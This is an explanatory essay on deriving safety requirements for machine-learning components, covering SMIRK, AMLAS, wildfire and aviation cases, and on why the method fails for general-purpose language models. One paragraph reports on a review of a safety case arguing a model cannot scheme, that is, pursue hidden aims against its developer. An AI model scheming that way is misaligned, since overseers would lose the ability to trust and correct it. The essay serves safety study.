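# Deriving safety requirements for a general-purpose AI model when there is no surrounding system to derive them from

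## What is a safety requirement for a machine-learning component?

A safety requirement is a testable statement of what a system, or part of it, must or must not do to prevent harm to people. Engineers have long written such requirements for brakes, valves and flight software, and more recently for machine-learning components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. In each case they start from the harm the finished system could do and work back to the part. That method is hard to follow when a company sells a large language model by itself, for customers to use as they choose, because there is no finished system to start from.

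*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a vocabulary that is older than machine learning. It presents the complete safety argument for one machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a car on country roads. A radar detects objects ahead, and software calculates the seconds until the car would hit them. A neural network then examines the camera image where the radar found an object and classifies it as a pedestrian or not. If the network identifies a pedestrian and a collision is imminent, a braking module applies the brakes at full power. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

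### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for writers of safety standards, defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for British defence contractors, covers only harm to people, including psychological injury. With SMIRK, the harm might be a pedestrian being run over, or a rear-end crash because the car stopped for no reason.

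A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. A car that fails to brake for a pedestrian is in a hazardous state even if the pedestrian jumps clear. (The ISO/IEC definition is broader and includes any potential source of harm, such as the sharp edge of a valve.) Borg and colleagues held a workshop to identify SMIRK's hazards and found two kinds. The system might miss a pedestrian and not brake. It might also brake when it should not, which they call ghost braking, for instance because the network mistakes a traffic cone for a person.

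Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and the likelihood depends partly on whether anyone can still avoid the harm once something goes wrong. The SMIRK team rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, with a high risk of death, but noted that the driver can still brake. Ghost braking is somewhat less severe but can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a "safe" product still carries some risk. What counts as tolerable depends on the context and on what a society accepts at the time.

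### From the system to the component

The Ministry of Defence defines a system as a combination of elements, with defined boundaries, that work together in a defined operating environment towards a given task or purpose. The elements may include people, procedures and data as well as hardware. A component is one of these elements. SMIRK's neural network, for example, is a component of a system that also contains the radar, the camera, the braking module, the rest of the car and the driver, and that operates on a certain kind of road.

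SMIRK's only system-level safety requirement is that it must brake if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian. The neural network cannot meet this requirement alone because it cannot brake the car, so engineers make it responsible for part of the work. Deciding how much, given what the other components do, is called allocation. The SMIRK team followed the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), in which engineers consider what else guards against the same hazard. The machine-learning component may have less demanding safety requirements if a conventional component duplicates its work or a person checks its output.

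For SMIRK, the allocation produced two requirements. The first, from the "if" half of the system requirement, is to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar data indicate a collision less than four seconds away. The second, from the "only if" half, is to reject false alarms from input that does not resemble the training data.

Borg and colleagues then added numerical requirements. One allows the component to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. A tester with labelled images can check whether the network meets this requirement. But testing the network alone can't show whether 7% is good enough, because that depends on how many images the camera delivers as the car approaches a pedestrian, how long the car takes to stop, and whether the driver is watching the road. The four-second limit also depends on the car, and the team checked it by calculating braking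 distances at different speeds.

### Why a component has no safety of its own

Safety engineers conclude from cases like this one that software can do damage only through the system around it. Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software in dangerous systems for nearly 40 years, makes this argument in her February 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, "Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?" Software only issues bits, she argues, and cannot itself catch fire or explode. The inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that launcher, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

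Leveson uses the example of a gun to distinguish safety from reliability. Firing a gun in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, endangers nobody. Firing it in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe, even though the gun works equally well there. She concludes that engineers can trace a hazard of the whole system down to the behaviour of its components, but cannot establish that the system is safe by showing that each component is safe in isolation. *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*, from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, likewise says that safety arises from the interactions between components, so engineers cannot find it by examining them one at a time.

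A component contributes to the hazards of the system that uses it. When SMIRK's network fails to detect a person, the error contributes to the system missing a pedestrian. If a shopkeeper used the same network to count passers-by, the same error would make the count wrong.

Leveson also says that in the hundreds of software-related accidents she has examined, the fault lay in the requirements, and she has never found a case where programmers wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This is one expert's experience, not a counted sample, but it helps explain why people in her field care where a requirement comes from. Testing can show that software meets a requirement, but not that the requirement is the right one.

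AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in March 2024, extends the argument to AI models. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad ends. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, grants many of their points but objects to the blanket claim, because some safety measures make sense inside the model and others in the system or setting around it. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. For example, SMIRK's machine-learning component is a good place to reject unfamiliar input, but the reason for rejecting it is a hazard of the car.

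### The safety case

Engineers in many industries have to produce a safety case, usually defined as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Hawkins and colleagues adopt this definition, and the Ministry of Defence uses almost identical wording. A safety case therefore applies only to a particular use and environment. SMIRK's safety case covers braking for pedestrians on rural roads, so it would not justify using the system in a city.

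*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what has to be true for the system to be safe enough, and the scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. A safety case differs from a file of test results because its argument explains why those results are sufficient.

Safety cases began in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the nuclear industry. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies had traditionally shown that their plant was safe by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their own systems as a whole. Safety cases made companies responsible for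 that assessment. Defence, aerospace, car making and healthcare have since adopted them. Evidence that they work is limited, however. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners think safety cases are effective, but that there are few empirical studies and that critics, including Leveson, fear a false sense of assurance.

### A model that is itself the product

A general-purpose model is an AI model that a company releases for many tasks without specifying each one. The most capable general-purpose models at any time are called frontier models. The organisation that trains and releases a model is its developer, and an organisation that builds someone else's model into its own product is an integrator. Habli (2025) observes in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that developers often present such models as independent of context and often deliberately avoid stating a well-defined purpose.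 How much a developer can find out about the use of its model depends on the form in which it releases the model.

The most familiar form is a chat service. The developer runs the model on computers it controls, and people type to it through a website or an app. Because the text passes through those computers, the developer can filter it, close an account or replace the model. But the developer does not learn who is really asking or what they do with the answer. A nurse may ask about the lethal dose of a drug in the same words as someone who intends to take it.

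Integrators get programmatic access to the model through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive outputs. Here too the developer can in principle inspect the text, but it sees only the traffic at one point in a product that somebody else designed. It may not know what checks the integrator applies to the output, or who will act on it. If a firm builds a tool to sort hospital patients by urgency, for example, the firm knows the clinical routine and which nurse reviews the result, but the developer may not know that a hospital is involved. The integrator is short of information too, unlike the SMIRK team, which knew both the model and the product it was built for. Habli points out that organisations which deploy a general-purpose model often lack the access to the model and its training data that they would need to estimate the likelihood of harm.

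Some developers publish the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines, train it further or remove its safeguards. The developer doesn't see any of this unless somebody reports it, and can't recall the copies.

Buhl and colleagues try to keep the classical definition of a safety case by reading its context broadly. They suggest that a frontier model's operational context is largely who can use the model and how, and that it will often be a wide release in which many people use the model for open-ended purposes. This reading is coherent, but it gives an engineer far less to work from. The SMIRK team could derive a four-second limit from "country roads" and a braking distance, but nobody can make a comparable calculation for a model that almost anyone can use for almost any purpose.

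### Two literatures and one question

Research on this problem comes from two groups, one working on machine-learning components and the other on frontier models. In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, guidance for machine-learning components based on the principle that safety considerations are meaningful only within a wider system and its operating context. Work on safety cases for frontier models grew rapidly in 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added them to their safety policies. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the older concern "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a context of use, such as a road layout with its speed limits and weather. It uses "upstream" safety for the newer concern with what a model might do in any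 context, such as explain how to make a bomb or evade human control.

Feakins and colleagues, who write from a safety-assurance perspective, complain that writers on frontier models have adopted the term "safety case" without much of its method. In their view, too many of these cases try to justify a finished model at release, whereas an aircraft engineer would have started with hazards and made design decisions to control them. The complaint has force, but it leaves open where the safety requirements for a general-purpose model should come from if the model has no enclosing system.

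The developer could assume a context, write requirements to fit it, and leave the integrator to check the assumptions against the real product. It could also work from threat models, which describe who might cause a particular harm, by what means and against what target. Many developers have adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards or a halt. A more mathematical proposal is to set a tolerable amount of harm and calculate what the model and its safeguards must achieve to stay within it. The remaining option is to treat the developer's own service as the system and carry out a hazard analysis on it, including its filters, staff and release decisions.

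## How are the requirements derived when the surrounding system is known?

AMLAS, the guidance the SMIRK team followed, divides the work on a machine-learning component into six stages. The requirements come from the first two. In stage 1, engineers decide what the component must do for the whole system to be safe. In stage 2, they turn this into requirements that a developer can test on a trained model. In the other four stages, they prepare the training data, train the model, test it and install it in the real system.

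Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for components that learn from labelled examples, such as image classifiers. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account of the method in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, and say they are primarily concerned with such traditional components, not large language models.

### What engineers need to know first

The first of Stage 1's four inputs is the set of safety requirements for the whole system. These come from a hazard analysis that engineers carry out before AMLAS begins, which has to specify how a wrong output from the component could contribute to each hazard. The requirements should also state how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing this on the performance of an existing system, a safety standard, or the judgement of people who know the setting well.

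Engineers also need a description of the operating environment. For a component that looks for cancer in X-ray images, this includes patients' sequence of appointments and checks, and how closely a clinician examines the output. Small differences can matter a great deal. For example, models that predict which intensive-care patients will die of COVID-19 are highly sensitive to the hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity.

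The third input is a description of the system, including the sensors that feed the component and the parts that act on its output. Engineers use it to see what else guards against each hazard. If a person checking the output is one of those safeguards, Hawkins and colleagues warn engineers to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

The last input describes the component's role and what passes in and out of it. In the X-ray example, it would list the types of machine that may supply the images, because the component may perform differently on each. A supplier who does not yet know the real system may have to assume some of this information.

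Engineers derive the safety requirements allocated to the component from these inputs. AMLAS gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. When the car is 50 metres away, the object detection component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing and locate them correctly. The requirement includes nothing about machine learning, so it would apply equally to a detector that used rules written by a programmer.

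### From a pedestrian to a rectangle of pixels

The neural network outputs bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the objects it has detected in a camera image, so in stage 2 engineers have to express "correct position" in terms of boxes. Hawkins and colleagues require every box to be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. The box around a person 1.8 metres tall could then be about 18 centimetres too tall.

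They go on to give examples of more detailed requirements. Two concern performance:

- The component must place a feature within 5 pixels of its actual position in each image.
- It must identify any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

Two more concern robustness:

- The component must perform as required in the whole range of lighting that the car will meet.
- It must identify a person whatever their pose in relation to the camera.

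Engineers have to go back to the inputs from stage 1 to judge whether these figures are strict enough. Five pixels may cover a few centimetres of road close to the car and much more in the distance, so the engineers need to know which camera the car has and where it is mounted. Hawkins and colleagues offer the numbers as illustrations and give no calculation for them.

AMLAS has a separate step for validating the requirements, which means checking that a component that met them would make the system safe. Experts can review the documents, or engineers can simulate the system with a component that exactly meets the requirements. For instance, they could simulate a car whose detector is always 5 pixels out and check whether it still stops in time.

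If engineers analyse the model's outputs and find a new way for it to fail, they have to return to the hazard analysis and may need to change a hazard's risk rating. They must also write down any assumption they discover, such as one about the camera's reliability, and may have to turn it into a requirement on another part of the system.

### Why a good accuracy score is not enough

AMLAS requires engineers to specify both performance and robustness because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A network might identify 93% of pedestrians in sunny photographs but miss most of them at dusk. Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble it. Engineers specify it by listing what can vary, such as the weather, sensor condition or patients' ethnicity, and how much it can vary.

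The performance requirements must apply to the particular outputs that the hazard analysis identified as dangerous. A general measure such as overall accuracy is not enough, because it counts all errors equally, whatever their consequences. A car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 30 mph drives too slowly, but one that misreads it as 70 mph may kill someone.

The 0.93 accuracy requirement in the pedestrian example is useful only if testers calculate accuracy from images that contain a person. Accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are correct, so if 95% of the test images show an empty crossing, a network that always answers "nobody there" will score 0.95 and pass.

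Hawkins and colleagues also advise against relying on one measure. A detector that responds to the faintest sign of a person will miss fewer people but raise more false alarms, so engineers usually have to set limits on both. Paterson and colleagues give the same advice, but their example shows how hard it is to follow. They set three requirements for a component that detects stop signs, covering missed signs, false detections and position errors. They combine these into a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a single score that developers commonly use to compare object detectors. They say engineers must still show that a model with this score meets all three requirements.

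### How strict does the requirement have to be?

To turn a tolerable rate of accidents into a requirement on one component, engineers need to know how often the dangerous situation arises and what else might prevent the harm. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

required miss rate = tolerable rate ÷ (encounters per hour × chance that nothing else catches the miss)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car is allowed to hit a pedestrian because of a missed detection at most once in 10 million hours of driving (10^-7 per hour). Every hour, it meets 10 pedestrians whom it would hit if it did not brake. It has a camera and a radar, and unlike the radar in SMIRK, this one can apply the brakes by itself. The radar fails to catch 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians that the camera misses. The camera's miss rate can then be at most 10^-7 ÷ (10 × 0.001) = 10^-5, or 1 pedestrian in 100,000. Without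 the radar, it could be at most 1 in 100 million.

The same camera and software would therefore be safe enough in one car and a thousand times too unreliable in another. The difference also determines whether anyone can test the requirement. To be 95% confident that a camera misses no more than 1 pedestrian in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. For 1 in 100 million, the tester would need about 300 million.

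The number in the calculation that is easiest to get wrong is the chance that nothing else detects a pedestrian the camera has missed. It has to reflect how the radar performs on those pedestrians, not on pedestrians in general. If heavy rain blinds the camera and also weakens the radar, so that the radar misses 1 in 10 of them instead of 1 in 1,000, the camera's allowance falls to 1 in 10 million.

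### A target taken from an existing service

The calculation also needs a tolerable rate to start from. One published project took its targets from a service already in use. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, applied AMLAS to a neural network aboard a group of eight small satellites. The network looks for fires in images of the ground and sends a short text alert to a ground station, which passes it to the fire service. They identified two hazards: the emergency services might miss a fire, or might go to one that does not exist. False alerts are dangerous because they take crews away from real fires, and people who receive too many may start to ignore them.

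The team wrote four safety requirements for the whole service and allocated three of them, in part, to the network.

| Requirement on the whole service | Requirement on the network | Basis for the requirement on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Locate an active fire to within 200 metres | Mark no point 6 pixels or more outside the real fire | 6 pixels represent 180 metres |
| Inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None | Timing depends on the satellites' orbits and the communication links |
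| Identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite images | Identify 95% of fires that meet an accepted threshold for labelling | The existing service misses 5% |
| Raise no more false alerts than the existing service | Raise no more than 52 false alerts a month | The existing service averages 52 a month |

The existing service is FIRMS, which uses data from NASA instruments. Comparing a new system with one that people already accept is a reasonable way to decide what is tolerable. Anyone reading the safety case can see where each number came from and where the derivation is weak.

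One weakness is that the network has the same required detection rate as the whole service, although the team says that other parts of the system share responsibility for the result. If the communication link lost 1 alert in 50, a network that identified exactly 95% of fires would leave the service detecting about 93%. Another weakness is that the 52 false alerts come from about 5,000 detections a month across the United States, while the new system is for Oregon. Hawkins and colleagues treat the national figures as indicative of the performance Oregon needs, but 52 false alerts a month would be a much higher proportion of the alerts in one state than in the whole country.

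The network's requirements also cover fewer fires than the service's. The team excluded night-time images, deserts and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres from the conditions in which the network has to perform. These exclusions may be sensible, but they mean that a network could meet all its requirements and still miss a fire at night.

### From each encounter to each image

A camera takes many images as a car approaches a sign or a pedestrian, so engineers have to convert a requirement on each encounter into a requirement on each image. Paterson and colleagues describe how to do this for their stop-sign detector. Engineers first decide how many signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this by the number of stop signs in 1,000 miles to find the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Then they consider how many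 images the camera will take of each sign and how many detections the car's decision software needs before it responds.

The network must therefore detect a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it. It must also keep false detections to less than 1% of images. Paterson and colleagues do not give values for the steps in between, so a reader cannot recalculate these figures. If the camera took 10 images a second, a 1% rate would allow a false stop sign every 10 seconds on average. That limit makes sense only if the decision software ignores isolated detections, so the requirement on the network depends on how somebody else designed that software.

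*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows the full arithmetic for an aviation example. The system warns pilots when an aircraft on the ground approaches an area marked with a "No Entry" sign, and a neural network detects the signs in images from a forward-facing camera.

Aviation engineers normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware. For software, they specify how rigorous the development process must be, depending on how serious a failure would be. Pai argues that a trained network can also have a failure probability, which is the proportion of wrong answers it would give over a very long run of typical inputs. He can then include the network in a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to calculate how failures of the parts combine into a failure of the whole.

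Aviation guidance classes a malfunction of this warning as minor and allows it at most once in 1,000 flight hours. From the fault tree, and on the assumption that a flight lasts four hours and passes two such signs, the component may fail to confirm a sign in no more than 2 taxi operations in 10,000. The component examines 12 images in succession and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the chance that the network misses the sign in a single image, the chance that the component fails is:

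P(failure) = the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i)

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The formula gives the permitted 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires the network to miss the sign in no more than 10% of images, for which the formula gives about 0.5 in 10,000. He also calculates that testers would need at least 26,393 independent sample images to check the network's error rate closely enough.

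The calculation assumes that the network's misses in different images are independent. Pai acknowledges that this is false, because successive images of the same sign are very similar. In the extreme case, where the network detects a sign in either all 12 images or none, a 10% miss rate per image would mean missing 10% of signs, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Pai replies that he uses the assumption only to set the requirements. The finished component must still meet the original target of 2 in 10,000 when tested on realistic sequences of images. This is a fair answer, but it means that the 10% figure is not evidence of safety by itself.

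The requirements also depend on the method used to derive them. In 2024, Dmitriev and colleagues analysed an earlier version of the same system with a different probability formula and allowed the network to miss the sign in 19% of images, nearly twice the share Pai allows. Pai says his requirements are too optimistic because he has not yet covered false alarms or robustness. The target was also fairly easy to meet because the pilot is still the main safeguard and the system only adds to it.

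### A derivation that stops short

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to trace a network's requirements back to a hazard. It examines a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a motorway. It starts with the requirement that the car must stay within the safe drivable area, with a chance of failure below 10^-8 per hour, and allocates 4.7 × 10^-9 of this to the perception system, which estimates where the car is in its lane. The estimate must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive images. The distance limit comes from the size of the safe area, and the time limit is there because a long run of wrong estimates might steer the car off the road, though a single one will not.

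The team then works out how accurate the lane-detecting network must be. Errors tend to persist from one image to the next, so they use a formula in which the chance of failure grows over the 143 images. They calculate that the network may be wrong in at most 2.7% of images, so its accuracy must be at least 0.973. But they set the final requirement at 0.889. They say they balanced the calculated figure against other protections in the system and test results, but they do not show how.

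The relaxed figure allows errors in 11.1% of images, about four times the calculated limit of 2.7%. Shahbeigi and colleagues also require recall (the share of real lane markings that the network detects) above 0.910 and precision (the share of its detections that are real) above 0.995, but they calculated both from the stricter limit. The step that should turn a safety target into a number for the developer to meet therefore depends on a judgement that a reader cannot check. They had little space and promise the full derivations in later work.

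Their treatment of robustness is more convincing. They divide the conditions in which the car will drive into smaller sets, such as a motorway in sunshine and the same motorway in rain, and attach performance requirements to each set. They add sets until they have covered every condition that affects the network. Engineers have to leave out conditions that make no difference, such as air temperature, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Paterson and colleagues list only six features for their stop-sign detector, including rain, fog and damage to the sign, but the possible values of those six features combine in 1,728 ways.

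### What remains hard

All these projects had a defined system, a known environment and a short list of hazards. Hawkins and colleagues still warn of a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and the explicit requirements that developers build and test it against. The gap widens as machines take over tasks that used to depend on human judgement. A driving instructor can tell a learner to watch out for pedestrians without explaining that this includes a child in a dinosaur costume or someone pushing a bicycle. A developer has to make sure that the network's requirements and training data cover such people, but cannot list them all.

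The same applies to decisions about risk. Society lets a qualified driver or doctor decide, within broad rules, what is safe enough in the circumstances. When a machine takes over the task, somebody has to decide this in advance and express the answer as a number. Hawkins and colleagues think it is very hard to write a credible set of concrete requirements, let alone a complete one, for an open environment such as a public road.

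Developers often avoid the problem by using the training data as the specification. If the data contain enough labelled pedestrians, for example, developers don't need to define "pedestrian". Hawkins and colleagues object that this works badly for rare events, which include most accidents, because the data contain few examples. The labels can also be unreliable. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey of the available methods, cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time.

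The survey found other gaps that make requirements hard to derive. Researchers have no agreed definition of robustness, and many study only one aspect of it, such as noise in images. High recall does not necessarily make a system safe, because the consequences of a miss depend on where it happens. For example, missing a speed-limit sign is less dangerous on an empty road than on a busy one. There are also few practical methods for tracing a requirement from the system to the model, and the link can break when developers retrain the model.

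Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that AMLAS sets out what engineers need to demonstrate but doesn't explain in any detail how to write the requirements or judge whether they are good enough. They say the same of SACE, the companion guidance for whole autonomous systems. Hawkins helped to write both. One partial remedy in the survey is to specify only what engineers can define with confidence, and to monitor the component in use for problems the specification did not cover.

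A safety case that follows AMLAS must explicitly state the assumption that the safety requirements allocated to the component are correct. The evidence for this belongs in the safety case for the whole system. The wildfire team, for example, took its four system requirements as given. This division of labour is sensible, since the people who train a network may know little about fighting fires. But if Leveson is right that accidents involving software usually begin with wrong requirements, the assumption covers the most important step.

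The derivation can also be wrong even when it is done carefully. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, for which engineers had followed AMLAS. When hospitals began to use it, a hazard emerged that nobody had identified during design: the system could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue on the map it gave the doctor. The engineers then re-evaluated their original hazard analysis. They could do this because they had one and knew what doctors were using the system for, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model usually starts without either.

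## Which steps fail when the model itself is the product?

Under AMLAS, developers need four things before they write a requirement for a machine-learning component: the safety requirements of the whole system, its operating environment, its design, and the component's role in it. The developer of a general-purpose model can supply only part of each. Suppose a company sells a large language model through an API, and the model occasionally misplaces a decimal point and states ten times the correct dose of a medicine.

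### The four inputs

The safety requirements of the whole system are the hardest for the developer to supply. The developer can list harms to avoid, such as poisoning, but the hazard analysis has to specify how a wrong output would contribute to a particular hazard. If the model gives ten times the correct dose of a medicine, the harm depends on how someone uses the answer. The same error could kill a child or put a mistake in a novel, so its severity is undefined.

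The developer also has no baseline for setting a tolerable level of risk. The wildfire team could use the service that fire crews already had, but a general-purpose model might replace a telephone nurse, a textbook or nothing at all. Habli adds that a risk has to be acceptable to somebody, and that the people affected, or representatives they trust, should take part in the decision. A developer can't consult a hospital's patients if it doesn't know that the hospital will use its model.

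The developer knows a little more about the operating environment. If it runs its own chat service, it can sample past conversations to estimate how often people ask about doses. But this is a poor guide to future exposure because each new application takes only a prompt, as Relins and Birks (2026) point out in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing. The model that drafts a police officer's emails can also summarise a witness statement or pick out the most urgent child-protection referral.

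The environment also determines the range of conditions in which a component has to be robust. For the lane-keeping system, engineers could list motorway conditions such as sunshine and rain. Robustness covers inputs that resemble the training data, and nobody can say where that resemblance ends for a model trained on billions of documents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a task can be new to the user and still closely resemble something in the training text, so success on it may not carry over to harder cases. A developer can usefully test dose questions in 20 languages, with spelling mistakes and at the end of long conversations, but without a defined range of conditions they can't show that these tests are enough.

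The third input is the design of the system, including its other protections. The developer can describe its own filters but not the integrator's checks, and it can't assume that those checks work independently of the model. An integrator might use a second copy of the model to check the first. McDermid and colleagues warn that even different models are likely to share limitations if they learned from the same data, so the second copy might accept the dose that the first got wrong.

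A safety case can lack a description of the system even when the developer is also the user. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the "AI model" was the language model alone or also included its memory, tools and guardrails. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but gave few details about which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or who would oversee them. Google DeepMind could presumably have supplied these details, but a developer whose customers build the rest of the system does not have them.

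The developer knows most about the last input, the component itself. It can specify what kinds of text and images the model accepts, how long they may be, and what the model outputs, but it can't specify the model's role. SMIRK's developers decided that their network should identify pedestrians and then trained it to do so. Developers of frontier models discover many capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). They may also update the model without telling its users. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says that a safety case should record how the system can change during the period it covers, but an integrator may not know that the model has changed.

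These gaps carry over into the second stage of AMLAS, where requirements must be measurable. Relins and Birks argue that nobody can quantify accuracy when a model's possible outputs are unbounded. For example, a summary of a witness statement can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. They cite Rein (2025), who gave models programming tasks with automatic tests and found that code that passed the tests was often still unfit for use.

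Their conclusion is right about the model as a whole but too strong for some individual tasks. A developer could ask the model 10,000 questions about doses, compare the answers with a medical reference book and count the errors. But the developer can't work out from the count how many errors are acceptable.

### One wrong dose in three products

Suppose that three companies build products on the same model: a tool for pharmacists, a triage service that advises patients directly, and an app for writing fiction. The numbers here are invented. Each product gives a million answers about doses a year, and each may cause at most one serious injury in ten years through a tenfold dose. One in ten people who take such a dose is seriously injured. The products differ only in how likely it is that somebody will take it. The calculation follows the one for the car's camera:

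permitted error rate = 0.1 injuries a year ÷ (1,000,000 answers a year × chance that somebody takes the dose × 0.1)

| Product | What happens to the wrong dose | Chance that somebody takes it | Permitted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist-checked tool | A pharmacist checks it before handing over the medicine | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unchecked triage service | A patient reads it at home | 1 in 2 | 1 in 500,000 |
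| Fiction-writing app | A character in a story takes it | 1 in 1 million | Every dose could be wrong |

The triage service needs the model to be 500 times more reliable than the pharmacists need it to be, and the fiction app needs no reliability. If the developer measured an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the model would be ten times more reliable than the pharmacists need, but in the triage service its errors would seriously injure about five people a year, 50 times the permitted number.

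The amount of testing differs just as much. To be 95% confident that the model meets the pharmacists' requirement, a tester would need about 3,000 independent answers without an error, compared with about 1.5 million for the triage service.

The permitted rate can also change within one product while the model stays the same:

- If the pharmacists are busy, or trust the tool too much, they might miss 1 wrong dose in 50. The limit would then fall to 1 in 20,000.
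- If a hospital used the tool on a ward for premature babies, where almost every tenfold dose would cause serious injury, the original limit would fall to 1 in 10,000.
- If the triage service gave ten times as many answers and the tolerable number of injuries stayed the same, its limit would fall to 1 in 5 million.

The developer may not hear about any of these changes. It could choose one of the figures as its target, but that would also mean choosing a product.

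### Why the strictest requirement does not work either

A cautious developer might try to meet the strictest requirement of any context. For the misplaced decimal point in a dose, this would be expensive but do little damage, since getting the dose right rarely makes a novel worse. The developer would still have to know which context was strictest. The larger problem is that the same behavior can be safe in one context and dangerous in another.

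A poison-control service, for instance, takes calls from parents who have found a toddler with an empty packet of tablets. Its staff need to know immediately how much of the drug is dangerous. A service for people at risk of self-harm has to withhold the same information. Suppose the poison-control service can accept a model that refuses at most 1 in 1,000 of these questions, while the self-harm service needs one that refuses at least 999 in 1,000. No single refusal rate meets both requirements, and a model that refused half the time would fail both services badly.

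SMIRK's developers also had to balance missed pedestrians against ghost braking. They could compare these hazards and settle on a trade-off because both arose in the same car. With a general-purpose model, the hazards belong to different organisations and threaten different people.

Different contexts can require different controls that don't conflict. McDermid and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that might work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, it must limit the force it uses on frail residents. In the factory, the most important control may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they start work. A manufacturer could fit both controls to every robot, at some cost, but no such combination exists for the overdose question.

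The developer could instead require the model to give the toxic amount if the integrator's instructions state that the user works in poison control, and to withhold it otherwise. A tester could check whether the model meets this requirement. But the requirement protects people only if the instructions are true, and the developer still has to choose what the model does when it has no instructions.

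### Three different problems with context

"Nobody knows how people will use the model" can describe three situations, and they need different remedies.

Sometimes the developer lacks information that somebody else has, as when a hospital uses the model without the developer's knowledge. The developer can ask its customers, require them to report certain uses, or study the traffic. Once it has the information, it can apply the classical method to the hospital's product.

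Even complete information would not make the work manageable. If 10,000 integrators each sent the developer a full description of their product, and each hazard analysis took one engineer two weeks, the analyses would take about 400 years of work, and many products would change before an engineer reached them. *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes defining specific operating conditions for AI systems, because they otherwise have too many applications and risks to assess. McDermid and colleagues point out that engineers still do most classical safety analysis by hand, and think that tools will have to take over some of it. Grouping similar uses might also help, but neither tools nor grouping would help much if the developer didn't know what the uses were.

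Deliberate misuse is a problem even when the model has one well-understood use. Somebody who wants to poison a relative asks for a lethal dose, and the model gives the correct answer. A limit on errors does not help, because a wrong answer might save the victim. Habli classes unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event. Safety engineers do examine whether a system is safe when it works as intended, but "intended" normally means intended by the designer, not by a malicious user.

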